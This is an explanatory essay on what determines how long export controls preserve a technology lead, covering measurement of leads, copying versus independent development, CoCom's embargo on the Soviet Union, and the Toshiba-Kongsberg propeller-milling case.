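# What determines how long export controls preserve a technology lead

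## How a technology lead is measured and what can shorten it

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. States have long used such controls to keep weapons from their enemies, and after the Second World War the United States and its allies extended them to dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military applications. From 1949 to 1994 they withheld computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The usual purpose is to preserve a technology lead, which is the number of years or months since the leader first had what the follower has now.

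A lead may also last because the rival lacks engineers or capital, or because its factories make poor use of what they buy. Added time is the part of the lead caused by the export control, calculated as the date the rival catches up under the control minus the date it would have caught up without it.

### What a control can act on

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers US export controls on civilian and dual-use goods. Its basic tool is the licence requirement, under which exporters of listed items apply for permission and BIS decides based on the item, destination, buyer and intended use. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions. Selling US-origin products or technology to anyone on the list requires a licence. A single package of controls in December 2024 added 140 names, according to *Understanding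 the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

US export controls also cover many goods that never enter the United States. According to K&L Gates's *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), they cover foreign products that contain certain controlled US content, and products that foreign firms make entirely abroad with certain US technology or software, or with equipment derived from that technology. Under the regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), some US content brings a foreign product under the controls only if it reaches a minimum share, while other content does so in any quantity. The provisions on goods made with US technology, called foreign direct product rules, allow Washington to stop a Taiwanese factory from selling a Taiwanese chip to a Chinese customer. Where BIS attaches such a rule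 to an entry on the Entity List, the factory needs a BIS licence before it ships, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

Export controls do not preserve a lead if a firm in a third country makes a comparable product without American inputs and its government lets the firm export it. Specialists call this foreign availability. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, the main international forum on export controls, does little to prevent it. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which compares CoCom with the present controls on China, points out that the arrangement's forty-two members share a control list but each decides for itself which exports to refuse.

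The effect of an export control depends heavily on what the government withholds. Withholding a finished good, such as a chip or an aircraft, stops the next delivery, but the rival keeps the ones it already has and can take them apart. Withholding production machines cuts off everything those machines would have made. Withholding parts and servicing affects equipment the rival already owns, since complex machines stop working without maintenance. In early 2025, US officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to keep staff of Tokyo Electron and ASML, two makers of chipmaking equipment, from servicing their machines in Chinese plants. Written information, such as blueprints, software and process recipes, is harder to control because copying it costs almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies.

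Export controls can also target people. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the October 2022 rules barred US persons from certain work in support of Chinese chipmaking, even where the items they worked on fell outside American jurisdiction. The reasoning appears in the Bucy Report, a 1976 US Defense Department study, which defined technology as "the specific know-how required to define a product that fulfills a need", together with the know-how to design and manufacture it, rather than as science or products. It therefore advised controlling that know-how. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes a drawback of this approach. Civilian and military industry use the same know-how, so controlling it affects a much wider range of trade than controlling, say, one model of computer.

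### Time, quantity and cost

The size of a technology lead depends on how it is measured. The United States put the F-22, a stealth fighter, into service in 2005, and China commissioned its counterpart, the J-20, in 2017. By date of service, the American lead was twelve years. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, scholars of military technology, disagreed with that measure in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 in several respects, so by performance the United States still led.

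Another way to measure the lead is to count aircraft. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, after building fewer than 200. By September 2025 the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, put Chinese output of the J-20 at 120 a year, according to *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* (The Strategist, 2025). At that rate, China would take less than two years to build as many J-20s as the United States built F-22s. This compares only two types of aircraft, and the United States also builds a newer stealth fighter, the F-35. A third measure is cost. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of 100 to 120 million dollars per J-20, against about 143 million for the F-22.

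A Chinese chipmaker with older tools may manage to print the same generation of chip as a foreign competitor, but with a lower yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) and therefore a higher cost per working chip. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written about a year after the October 2022 rules, added that a firm with cheap state-backed capital and a protected home market can bear the higher cost. The competitor's lead in time would then be gone, though the control would still raise the Chinese firm's costs.

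A gap in quantity converts into time if one knows how fast the leader's stock grows. Let R be the leader's stock divided by the follower's, and g the factor by which the leader's stock multiplies each year. Some number of years ago, L, the leader's stock was smaller than it is today by a factor of g to the power L. It equalled the follower's present stock when that factor was R. Hence:

lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

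If the leader has four times as many chips as the rival and its stock doubles yearly, the lag is ln(4) / ln(2), or two years. The same fourfold gap means something else at other rates of growth:

| Leader's stock each year | Twofold gap | Fourfold gap | Tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| grows by half (g = 1.5) | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 5.7 years |
| doubles (g = 2) | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
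| quadruples (g = 4) | 0.5 years | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

A control that turns a twofold gap into a fourfold one thus adds 1.7 years if the leader's stock grows by half each year, but only six months if it quadruples each year. When growth is fast, even a large lead in quantity can amount to a short lead in time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute, or processing power, used to train the leading AI systems has doubled about every six months, which means it has quadrupled each year. That figure describes the largest training runs, and a country's total stock of chips may not grow at the same rate.

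The formula assumes steady growth. Suppose the leader's stock stood at 20 for years and then jumped to 100 in the last twelve months, while the follower has 25. The ratio is four, but the leader passed 25 less than a year ago, so the true lag is under a year, whatever average growth rate is used in the formula. The formula also measures only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How long the follower needs to catch up depends on its own annual growth factor, f. If f exceeds g, the follower catches up in ln(R) / (ln(f) − ln(g)) years. For example, a follower that triples its stock each year closes a fourfold gap with a leader that doubles its stock in 3.4 years. If both double their stock each year, the follower stays two years behind.

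Added time is harder to measure than any of these because nobody can observe when the rival would have caught up without the control. Suppose the leader introduced a machine in 2020 and the rival, under a control, built its equal in 2030. The lead lasted ten years. If the rival would have bought or built one by 2026 without the control, the control added four years. It added none if the rival would have taken until 2030 either way, and the added time is negative if the control made the rival catch up sooner by pushing its firms to domestic suppliers, who then learned faster. An analyst can estimate the date without the control from the rival's pace before the control, or from its progress in a similar technology that stayed on sale. Both estimates are unreliable because governments do not choose which technologies to control at random.

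The length of a technology lead is easily confused with the time that export controls add to it. In 1978, Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export-control work, estimated that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. That range is the length of the lead, and it doesn't show how much of the lead the controls produced. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's own inability to absorb and spread foreign technology.

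### Four ways to close the gap

A rival that lacks a technology can obtain it, copy it, develop its own or do without, and in practice countries combine these approaches. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Buy, Build, or Steal*, an American study of Chinese military aviation, treats reverse engineering as buying or stealing followed by building. It attributes a country's choice of approaches to four factors: the general level of its industry, the capacity of the particular sector, the willingness of foreigners to sell, and its bargaining power over them. An export control directly affects the willingness to sell but can do little about the state of the rival's industry.

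Obtaining the controlled good is usually the fastest way to shorten a lead, and its speed depends on how many sellers there are and how well the authorities can track each item. Some purchases are legal. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains that under present US policy China can still buy some advanced chips under licence, certain chipmaking tools and software, and technology for older generations of chips. A buyer who sees a control coming can also stock up. BIS therefore issued its 2022 and 2023 chip rules as "interim final" rules, which it could enforce before the public comment period ended, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2024). Allied governments moved more slowly, and Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy Dutch and Japanese machines.

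After the control takes effect, barred customers can still obtain chips through diversion, which includes smuggling, front companies and resale through third countries. A chip control works only if someone can check who uses the chip after the sale, detect resale abroad and prevent the barred customer from renting equivalent computing power over the internet. Ansari observes that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. A rival that obtains enough foreign chips closes the gap for that generation, but has to find a supplier again for the next.

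Copying shortens a lead more when the specimen or stolen file contains more of the necessary knowledge, and when the copier already has more of the rest. A copier can learn how to make a simple mechanical device by examining it, but can learn very little about how to make a jet engine or a modern chip that way.

Independent development is generally the slowest route to begin, and its pace depends on the country's whole system for producing new technology. It is also the only route by which a follower can overtake the leader. The first three-quarters of the work may be the same as copying, since developers also study the leader's products. The two differ once developers have to solve a problem that the leader has not solved, or has solved in a way they cannot see.

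How well a rival can do without a technology depends on how close a substitute it has. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview for The Diplomat, Gady (2019) pointed out to the two scholars that a long-range anti-ship missile costs from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a little over a million, while an American aircraft carrier costs over $13 billion. A state that can threaten carriers has less need of its own. Mauro Gilli agreed about the price but replied that China was still building carriers, fighters and attack submarines. A countermeasure can cancel an opponent's advantage in one place, but it does not let its owner project power across an ocean. A substitute can therefore make a lead matter less without shortening it, and a measure in years will not capture that effect.

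### Inventing, absorbing and knowing how

Copying and independent development require different abilities. Independent development depends on national innovation capacity, which is a country's ability to produce and commercialise new technology over the long run. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Michael Porter and Scott Stern, who gave the idea its standard form in 2002, traced this capacity to resources shared across the economy (scientists, research spending, education, patent law), conditions in particular industries, and the links between the two. They measured it mainly by patents.

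Absorptive capacity is the ability to understand, use, spread and improve technology obtained from elsewhere. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term in 1990 for firms, and argued that it depends mainly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. For example, a company that has never made turbine blades learns little from a competitor's blade. Research spending therefore helps a firm understand other people's products as well as develop its own.

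Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by doing and that drawings and manuals do not fully convey. Tacitness is a property of the knowledge, not of the country trying to acquire it. Gilli and Gilli give the example of Fogbank, the code name for a warhead material that American plants produced in the 1980s. When the US Navy later needed more, repeated attempts to make it failed. Few records of the process survived, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Success took ten years and more than 90 million dollars. The United States had the laboratories, the money, the motive and full legal rights to the design, but still could not quickly reproduce a material it had made before.

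The abilities to innovate, absorb foreign technology and adopt technology widely reinforce each other. In a paper on China's industrial development, Hou et al. (2016) found that strong in-house research makes it easier to learn the tacit part of a foreign technology. Yet a country can be strong in one ability and weak in another. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues that forecasts of Chinese technological supremacy rest on patents, papers and research budgets, which are signs of innovation, while Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software. It draws a parallel with the Soviet Union of the 1960s. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues nearly the opposite, that Soviet industry could not absorb the technology it obtained but Chinese firms are successfully absorbing banned technology and innovating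 with it.

The figures differ partly because they cover different businesses. The pessimistic ones describe the average business in a very large economy, while the optimistic ones describe leading companies such as the telecommunications firm Huawei. Leading companies matter more to how long a lead in fighters or chips lasts, because only a handful of companies make them. The average business is a better guide to how a technology affects national wealth.

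### Why a copier stays behind, and whether copying has become harder

A follower who only copies cannot catch up with a leader who keeps introducing new products. Let a be the time from the leader's introduction of a product until the follower obtains a specimen or the plans, and r the time the follower then needs to reproduce it. The follower's newest product is always one that the leader introduced at least a + r earlier. Suppose the leader introduces a new generation every two years, starting in year 0, and the follower takes one year to obtain each generation and three more to reproduce it. The copy of the first generation appears in year 4, when the leader introduces the third, and the copy of the second appears in year 6, when the leader introduces the fourth. The lag is four years when each copy appears and grows to almost six before the next one.

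Economists have worked with this idea since 1966, when Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps modelled technology in use as the frontier technology of some years earlier, with a delay that shrinks as the population becomes better educated. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *From assimilation to innovation*, apply a later form of this approach to China's catch-up with the United States. The simple version shows where a control can help. Stopping sales lengthens *a*, while withholding machines, servicing and experienced people lengthens *r*. If spies steal a design before its launch, *a* can be negative. The formula no longer applies once the follower begins to design its own next generation.

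How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader's technology is improving. A follower four years behind has a product a quarter as good as the leader's if performance doubles every two years, but one nearly as good if the technology has matured and hardly improves.

Gilli and Gilli argue, in effect, that for advanced weapons r has grown by more than globalisation and computer espionage have shortened a. They are challenging the "advantage of backwardness", the economist Alexander Gerschenkron's idea that latecomers progress quickly because they can borrow what pioneers had to invent. They argue that borrowing is quick only if the skills needed to use foreign knowledge are easy to build or buy and the knowledge can move between countries.

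Around 1900, civilian manufacturing skills and stolen designs were more useful for copying weapons than they are now. Industry used the same machine tools for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and in the First World War Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting to make them. Since then, the number of parts in a combat aircraft has risen from hundreds in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s, and onboard software has grown from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Every added part can interfere with others. Tolerances have shrunk so much that three screw heads sticking out slightly can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Civilian factories don't develop such precision because they have no use for it. The knowledge has also become tacit, and former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors note that knowledge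 is hard to steal when it can't be written down. It is scattered over thousands of specialists, so one defector or one stolen archive yields only a fragment.

The paper tests this by comparing two rising powers. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all others obsolete, in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its naval chief obstructed research on turbines, but it matched the design within three to five years and by 1914 was ahead in armour and perhaps in guns. Krupp's steelworks and the chemical industry supplied much of what the shipyards lacked. China had far more help in trying to match the American F-22 fighter. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, it had the wreckage of an earlier American stealth aircraft, and foreign aerospace firms had invested heavily in its industry. After twenty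 years of work, its J-20 still fell short of the F-22. China was chosen because it should have been an easy case for the view that the paper argues against, so its difficulties carry some weight as evidence.

The battleship Dreadnought and stealth aircraft differ in more than complexity, though. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a reply in The Diplomat by Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, argues that Dreadnought was an "architectural" innovation, a new arrangement of existing guns, engines and armour, and that Japan and the United States had reached the concept before Britain. Stealth came out of research at the frontier. A fairer modern equivalent of the battleship would be precision-guided munitions, which also combine existing parts and which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. Many industrial countries are capable of fielding cruise and ballistic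 missiles, and whether they do is largely a matter of choice.

This objection seriously weakens the historical claim, since the apparent change between 1906 and 2017 may be a difference between two sorts of technology that both exist in every period. It does less damage to the claim about fighters. A few months later, in *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) themselves emphasized such systems, describing imitation as increasingly demanding "especially for naval and aerial platforms" that have to operate against a capable enemy. Against the idea that a determined state can always find a way, they argue that some production skills take decades of practice, which neither political will nor money shortens by much.

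Farley noticed that Gilli and Gilli attribute China's delay to complexity and say little about legal barriers, although patents and export controls had for years kept Chinese firms from parts of the industrial base that stealth aircraft depend on. If these barriers made tools and components harder to get, they caused some of those twenty years of delay. China's large purchases and thefts suggest that this share is modest, but comparing China with Imperial Germany cannot show how large it is, because both the technology and the restrictions differed.

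## Soviet microelectronics and machine tools under the Western embargo

Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet Union for more than forty years, but Soviet chip factories still acquired thousands of Western machines. Even with this equipment, they trailed the West by years. A Leningrad shipyard acquired only eight Japanese milling machines, which American officials blamed for making Soviet submarines much quieter.

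### CoCom's lists and exceptions

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris in January 1950. In mid-1985 its fifteen members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and Spain. No treaty bound them. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes a "gentlemen's agreement" with three secret lists, one each for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods. The dual-use list included goods used mainly to make arms, goods that embodied unique know-how of military value, and goods that the communist countries lacked and were unlikely to produce themselves. To apply the last test, officials had to judge how quickly Soviet industry would fill a gap without help.

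A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed every other CoCom member to agree to an exception, but governments decided for themselves on the less sensitive half of the dual-use list. CoCom had about a dozen staff and a yearly budget of roughly $500,000, and it had no computer before 1976. It depended on each government to police its own exporters and bring doubtful sales to the committee, and it could not punish a member that broke the rules.

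In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused because the presses could help Soviet aircraft makers, then relented because France was already supplying comparable machines. CoCom still rejected the exception because France had never admitted to supplying them. The control therefore blocked the company that had asked permission but did not keep comparable presses from the Soviet Union.

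CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members agreed on a narrow list, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions rose into the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles. Policy hardened again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls* recounts that in January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in twenty-five years, and its members began to shift their attention from products to technology.

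### From products to know-how

The Bucy report, formally the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), provided the intellectual basis for that shift. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force that wrote it. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors, and ranked seventeen ways technology passes between countries. Ready-to-run factories, licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures ranked highest, while trade exhibits, sales brochures and products sold without maintenance data ranked lowest. The more actively the seller taught the buyer, the higher the method ranked. Taking a purchased product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently designed and manufactured it.

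The task force wanted officials to focus on three kinds of export: detailed design and manufacturing instructions, products that came with extensive technical support, and "keystone" equipment. A keystone machine is the one unusual machine that a production line needs when all the others are general-purpose. A country that already has the rest of the line can gain a great deal from buying it.

The report also offers a theory of how long controls can preserve a lead. The leader must find each improvement itself, while the follower makes its own improvements and also picks up knowledge that is spreading anyway. If both countries are making small improvements along the same path, the gap narrows with or without controls. A conceptual breakthrough is easier to protect because few people understand it at first, and the follower may need to gain experience in an unfamiliar field before using it.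 The task force therefore expected controls to prolong a lead from a breakthrough more than one from accumulated small improvements.

The task force proposed to control know-how more tightly and, in return, to free most finished products from control. Many of its members came from firms that sold such products, so the proposal also suited their employers. Washington was more willing to tighten controls on know-how than to lift them on products. The Defense Department compiled an 800-page Militarily Critical Technologies List, and in the 1980s it still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

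### How the Soviet Union obtained Western technology

Much of the evidence comes from a KGB officer code-named Farewell, whom Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* identifies as Vladimir Vetrov. In 1981 he gave Western intelligence papers on the plans, organisation and finances of the Soviet effort to collect technology, including the Soviet side's own figures for what it had gained. The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) made much of this material public. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of its 1987 report on export controls, uses the papers but warns that the officials who wrote them may have inflated their successes to impress their superiors.

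The Soviet Union ran two programmes to acquire Western technology. In the first, the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw all weapons development, gathered requests from designers in twelve ministries for particular documents and single pieces of equipment. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year for these purchases, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. Collectors brought back some 100,000 documents a year, about nine-tenths unclassified, and fully satisfied more than 3,500 requests between 1976 and 1980. In the second, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services bought production machinery in bulk for direct use in factories.

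Directorate T, which the KGB had set up in 1963 to acquire Western technology, had about 1,000 officers, including nearly 300 abroad who posed as science attachés, trade officials and visiting academics. Military intelligence, the GRU, had about 1,500 officers abroad, all of whom collected technical information as part of their work. The GRU probably met two to ten times as many requests from several of the main arms ministries as the KGB did.

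For bulk purchases, Soviet officials often hired private traders to divert the goods. The officials agreed the contract in Moscow, where Western police could not watch, and paid by letter of credit. The trader found the goods, set up front companies, arranged the shipping and sometimes installed the equipment. One trader, a West German named Richard Mueller, at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large American VAX computers, which Soviet engineers wanted for designing chips, through firms in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it arrived.

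In 1982 John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, stated that the Soviet Union had obtained some 75 percent of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services, including what they had collected openly. The Defense Department later used a different breakdown, reporting that the Soviet services and their East European partners satisfied 60 to 70 percent of all the requests that the Military Industrial Commission met, and about 90 percent of those that Soviet officials considered most significant.

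These percentages show who collected the technology, but are a poor guide to how well export controls worked. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), the Soviet science committee turned to the intelligence services for technology it could not get openly or legally. The controls therefore shifted collection towards those services. The National Academies panel added that licensing does little against espionage.

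### Four figures for the lead

American officials and experts produced several estimates of how far the Soviet Union was behind. They differ widely:

| Estimate | What it covers | Technology lead |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | about 2–5 years |
| US Department of Defense, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| US Department of Defense, for the mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
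| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technologies, on average | about 5–10 years |

If the lead in microelectronics shrank steadily from eleven years in 1975 to five in 1985, it was about nine years when Mountain made his estimate. His highest figure is little more than half that. Lack of information probably does not explain the difference, because he worked for the same department and had sat on the Bucy task force.

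A likelier explanation is that the estimates date different events. A country may produce a few working chips of a new type years before its factories can make them in quantity with an acceptable yield, and its armed forces may get the first ones. Shortly after Mountain's estimate, the CIA revealed that the Soviet Union had caught up faster than expected in putting integrated circuits into weapons. The lead would be shorter if measured by weapons than by factories. The National Academies panel similarly found that many Soviet weapons in the field were as modern as Western ones, although Soviet technology in general was not. The Soviet Union put great effort into producing arms, and Western weapons often contained older technology than commercial products did.

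The Defense Department credited Western equipment with most of the fall in the Western lead from 10–12 years to 4–6. Soviet buyers had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment, some of it not subject to export controls, for a large programme of new factories. Taken literally, the two estimates of the lead mean that Soviet industry moved from the Western level of about 1964 to that of about 1980 in ten years. At that rate it would have caught up by about 1993, but the department predicted that the gap would widen because newer chips were harder to copy. New machines bring a factory up to their own generation of technology, but reaching the next generation requires another set. A fall in the lead that comes from re-equipping factories is therefore a poor guide to how the lead will change afterwards.

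The department and the panel also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was catching up. The department believed that it had narrowed the gap in nearly all key fields. The panel found that it did not appear to be closing the gap in most dual-use technologies, and suspected that reliance on outdated Western equipment might even have widened it, particularly in computing. Microelectronics may have been an exception to the panel's general finding. Part of the disagreement could also come from how each used the Farewell papers. The department relied heavily on these papers, which recorded acquisitions rather than finished factories.

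None of the four figures estimates added time, but the Pentagon did try to value the controls in money. According to its studies, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if the controls disappeared, and the United States would then have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more to keep up. The National Academies panel found the Pentagon's method and conclusions unconvincing.

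Soviet officials estimated the time they saved on individual projects. Documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter, for example, saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development. Across the whole programme, Western material shortened research by up to two years for advanced projects and up to five for early-stage ones. Yet the Defense Department observed that the basic time needed to get a new weapon into service remained about the same. The gains went into more sophisticated weapons, so adding up the years saved on each project would greatly overstate how much sooner the Soviet Union caught up.

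### Why access did not bring parity

The historian Chris Miller blames the Soviet lag on the strategy of copying, because Western firms had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced and equipped a Western-style plant. The KR580IK80A microprocessor, for example, was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and its makers imitated even the part number. Soviet forces used such chips in many military systems, but each was based on a design that Intel had already moved beyond.

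Copying also became harder as chips grew more complex. According to the US Department of Defense, an engineer copying a newer chip had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and then master the manufacturing steps. The first two tasks require patience and good instruments, while the third depends on tacit knowledge that the finished chip barely reveals. The National Academies panel noted that even American firms needed great care and considerable time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, although they had all the equipment and full process details.

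Buying whole plants did not solve the problem either. The economist Philip Hanson found that in the Soviet chemical industry, which imported a large amount of Western equipment, the first wave of imports led to continued dependence, and Soviet industry did not spread the technology or become self-sufficient. Plant managers were very unwilling to work things out for themselves. In one case they made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it said to use both hands, make three turns, and turn in a specified direction.

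Soviet managers were cautious about installing new processes because central planners judged them by whether they met production quotas, and installation interrupted production. A manager who went ahead risked missing the quota for little gain, whereas a Western firm could win customers and large profits by taking the same risk. New processes also need new parts and materials, and Soviet factories had few direct links with suppliers in other industries. Secrecy kept research institutes apart from one another and from the design bureaus that were supposed to use their results.

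The Bucy task force had expected the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to be able to use foreign know-how in the fields it studied. It reasoned that a country can do so if it has a clear goal with enough resources behind it, competent people, and a supporting industry that can provide parts and instruments, and it believed that they met all three conditions. They certainly met the first two, but the third was much more doubtful. The task force also did not consider whether managers had any reason to want the new technology.

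*Hard Then, Harder Now* maintains that absorptive capacity mattered more than access. The Soviet chemical industry is good evidence for this, because Western firms openly sold it equipment and explained how to use it, yet it still failed to become self-sufficient. The chip industry is weaker evidence, because the embargo affected absorption as well as access. Smugglers could deliver a furnace and sometimes set it up, but they could seldom provide what the Bucy task force had ranked highest, which was long and active teaching by the firm that knew the process. Some of what looks like Soviet inability to learn therefore arose because Soviet buyers had to rely on sellers who could not teach them.

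Despite this separation, firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet semiconductor plant. The Soviet Union still lagged behind, which again suggests that something other than a lack of access to Western technology was holding it back.

The arms industry had a much better chance of using what it obtained. It had first claim on money, equipment and the best scientists, and it could order other factories to cooperate. In tanks and other armour, Soviet designers used Western technology to extend a capability that already equalled or exceeded the West's. An embargo could do more harm to such an industry because it would have used the items it was denied. Soviet figures indicate that collectors fully or partly satisfied only about a third of the Military Industrial Commission's requests each year. The Defense Department took this as a sign that export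 controls, counterintelligence and company security were having some effect. But the number of requests was growing by about 15 percent a year, which partly explains the low success rate.

Hanson judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, because it helped to delay their development. This is compatible with his findings on chemicals. Soviet civilian industry wasted much of what it could buy legally, so denying it more would have changed little. The military was better at using technology, so it had more to lose. By the same reasoning, access matters more for China, whose firms absorb foreign technology far better.

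No one yet knows how many years the embargo added to the Soviet military's technology lag. It probably caused only part of the lag, because the Soviet economy would have held the country back even with free access to Western machines.

### Eight milling machines for a Leningrad shipyard

Navies find submarines by listening for noise, including the noise of their propellers. Turning blades can lower the water pressure so much that bubbles form and collapse noisily. Smoother and more precisely shaped blades are quieter. Cutting them from a large piece of bronze or steel takes a computer-controlled milling machine that can move along many axes at once. CoCom allowed its members to sell the Soviet Union machines that could move along two axes at once, but not three or more.

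John Walker, an American, sold US Navy secrets to the KGB with the help of his family. Wrubel recounts that Soviet officials learned from Walker's information that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers, and began to look for better machine tools in the West. In 1980 Tekmashimport, a state trading organisation with links to the KGB, contacted Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba held just over half the shares.

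Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in breach of CoCom rules. The French government later excused those sales on the ground that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, an investigation that Toshiba commissioned found that the president of Toshiba Machine had ordered the export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". One member's breach thus removed another firm's reason to comply, since refusing a sale that a competitor will make loses revenue without keeping the technology from the buyer.

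King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two Soviet orders for machine tools. In April 1981 the Soviet Union ordered four MBP-110 machines for $17.4 million. Each had nine axes, stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller thirty feet across. In April 1983 it ordered four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled the large machines and software for designing and making propellers.

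The sellers got the machines and computers past two governments by lying about them. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the nine-axis machine was a TDP 70/110, a two-axis model that was legal to export, and said it was for a civilian electricity utility in Leningrad. It described the later machines as drilling equipment. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computers were for the simpler machine, and labelled them as spare parts. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the companies had also downgraded the large machines before shipping them, and that Kongsberg employees restored them in Leningrad. An inspector who opened the crates might therefore have found nothing illegal. The ministries relied on the exporters' own descriptions, and a large trading house, C. Itoh, handled the export, which made the transaction look ordinary.

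Two of the large machines were in place at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad by December 1983, and the four smaller ones were working by late 1984. Western governments did not act until 1987. According to one account, a Wako Koeki employee who had fallen out with his colleagues reported the sale to CoCom; according to another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the cause. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. The Soviet Union kept the machines, although the penalty was several times the value of the contracts and may have deterred others.

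Estimates of the damage are much less reliable than the account of the sale. Some claimed that the machines very quickly made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, and put the harm to the US Navy at $1 billion to $100 billion. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) mentioned an American figure of about $30 billion for a new generation of anti-submarine equipment. That figure is the cost of restoring the American advantage, and the navy would have had to pay some of it anyway as Soviet submarines improved.

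The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported the company's argument that the Soviet Union already had the technology, because French equipment for making submarine propellers was in the country. Toshiba had an interest in saying so, but the French sales are well established. If the French machines were good enough, Toshiba's machines added capacity and perhaps precision but did not give the Soviet navy an entirely new capability.

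The dates support part of this defence. The first Toshiba machines were not in place until the end of 1983, and Soviet yards then needed time to cut propellers and fit them to submarines, so any quieting that Western sensors picked up before about 1984 must have had another cause. The Soviet navy was also trying to reduce noise in other ways. In 1985, two years before the scandal, the US Department of Defense listed instruments for analysing sound among the Western goods that the Soviet Union had acquired to make its submarines quieter. Engineers can use these instruments to find sources of noise inside a vessel, which a better propeller does not reduce. The Toshiba machines very probably improved Soviet propellers, but how much of the overall quieting they explain is open to dispute.

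Even a modest contribution from eight machines would be a large result. In two years of the early 1970s, Soviet buyers illegally obtained at least 240 pieces of chipmaking equipment, and they kept buying for a decade without reaching parity. The results differed mainly because of what the buyers had to add themselves. Soviet shipbuilders already built nuclear submarines and knew how to cast and fit a propeller, but they lacked a machine that could cut the blades precisely enough. This makes the Toshiba machine a keystone in the Bucy report's sense. A chip factory needs dozens of different machines, very pure materials and a process that works at every step, so one missing skill can ruin the yield.

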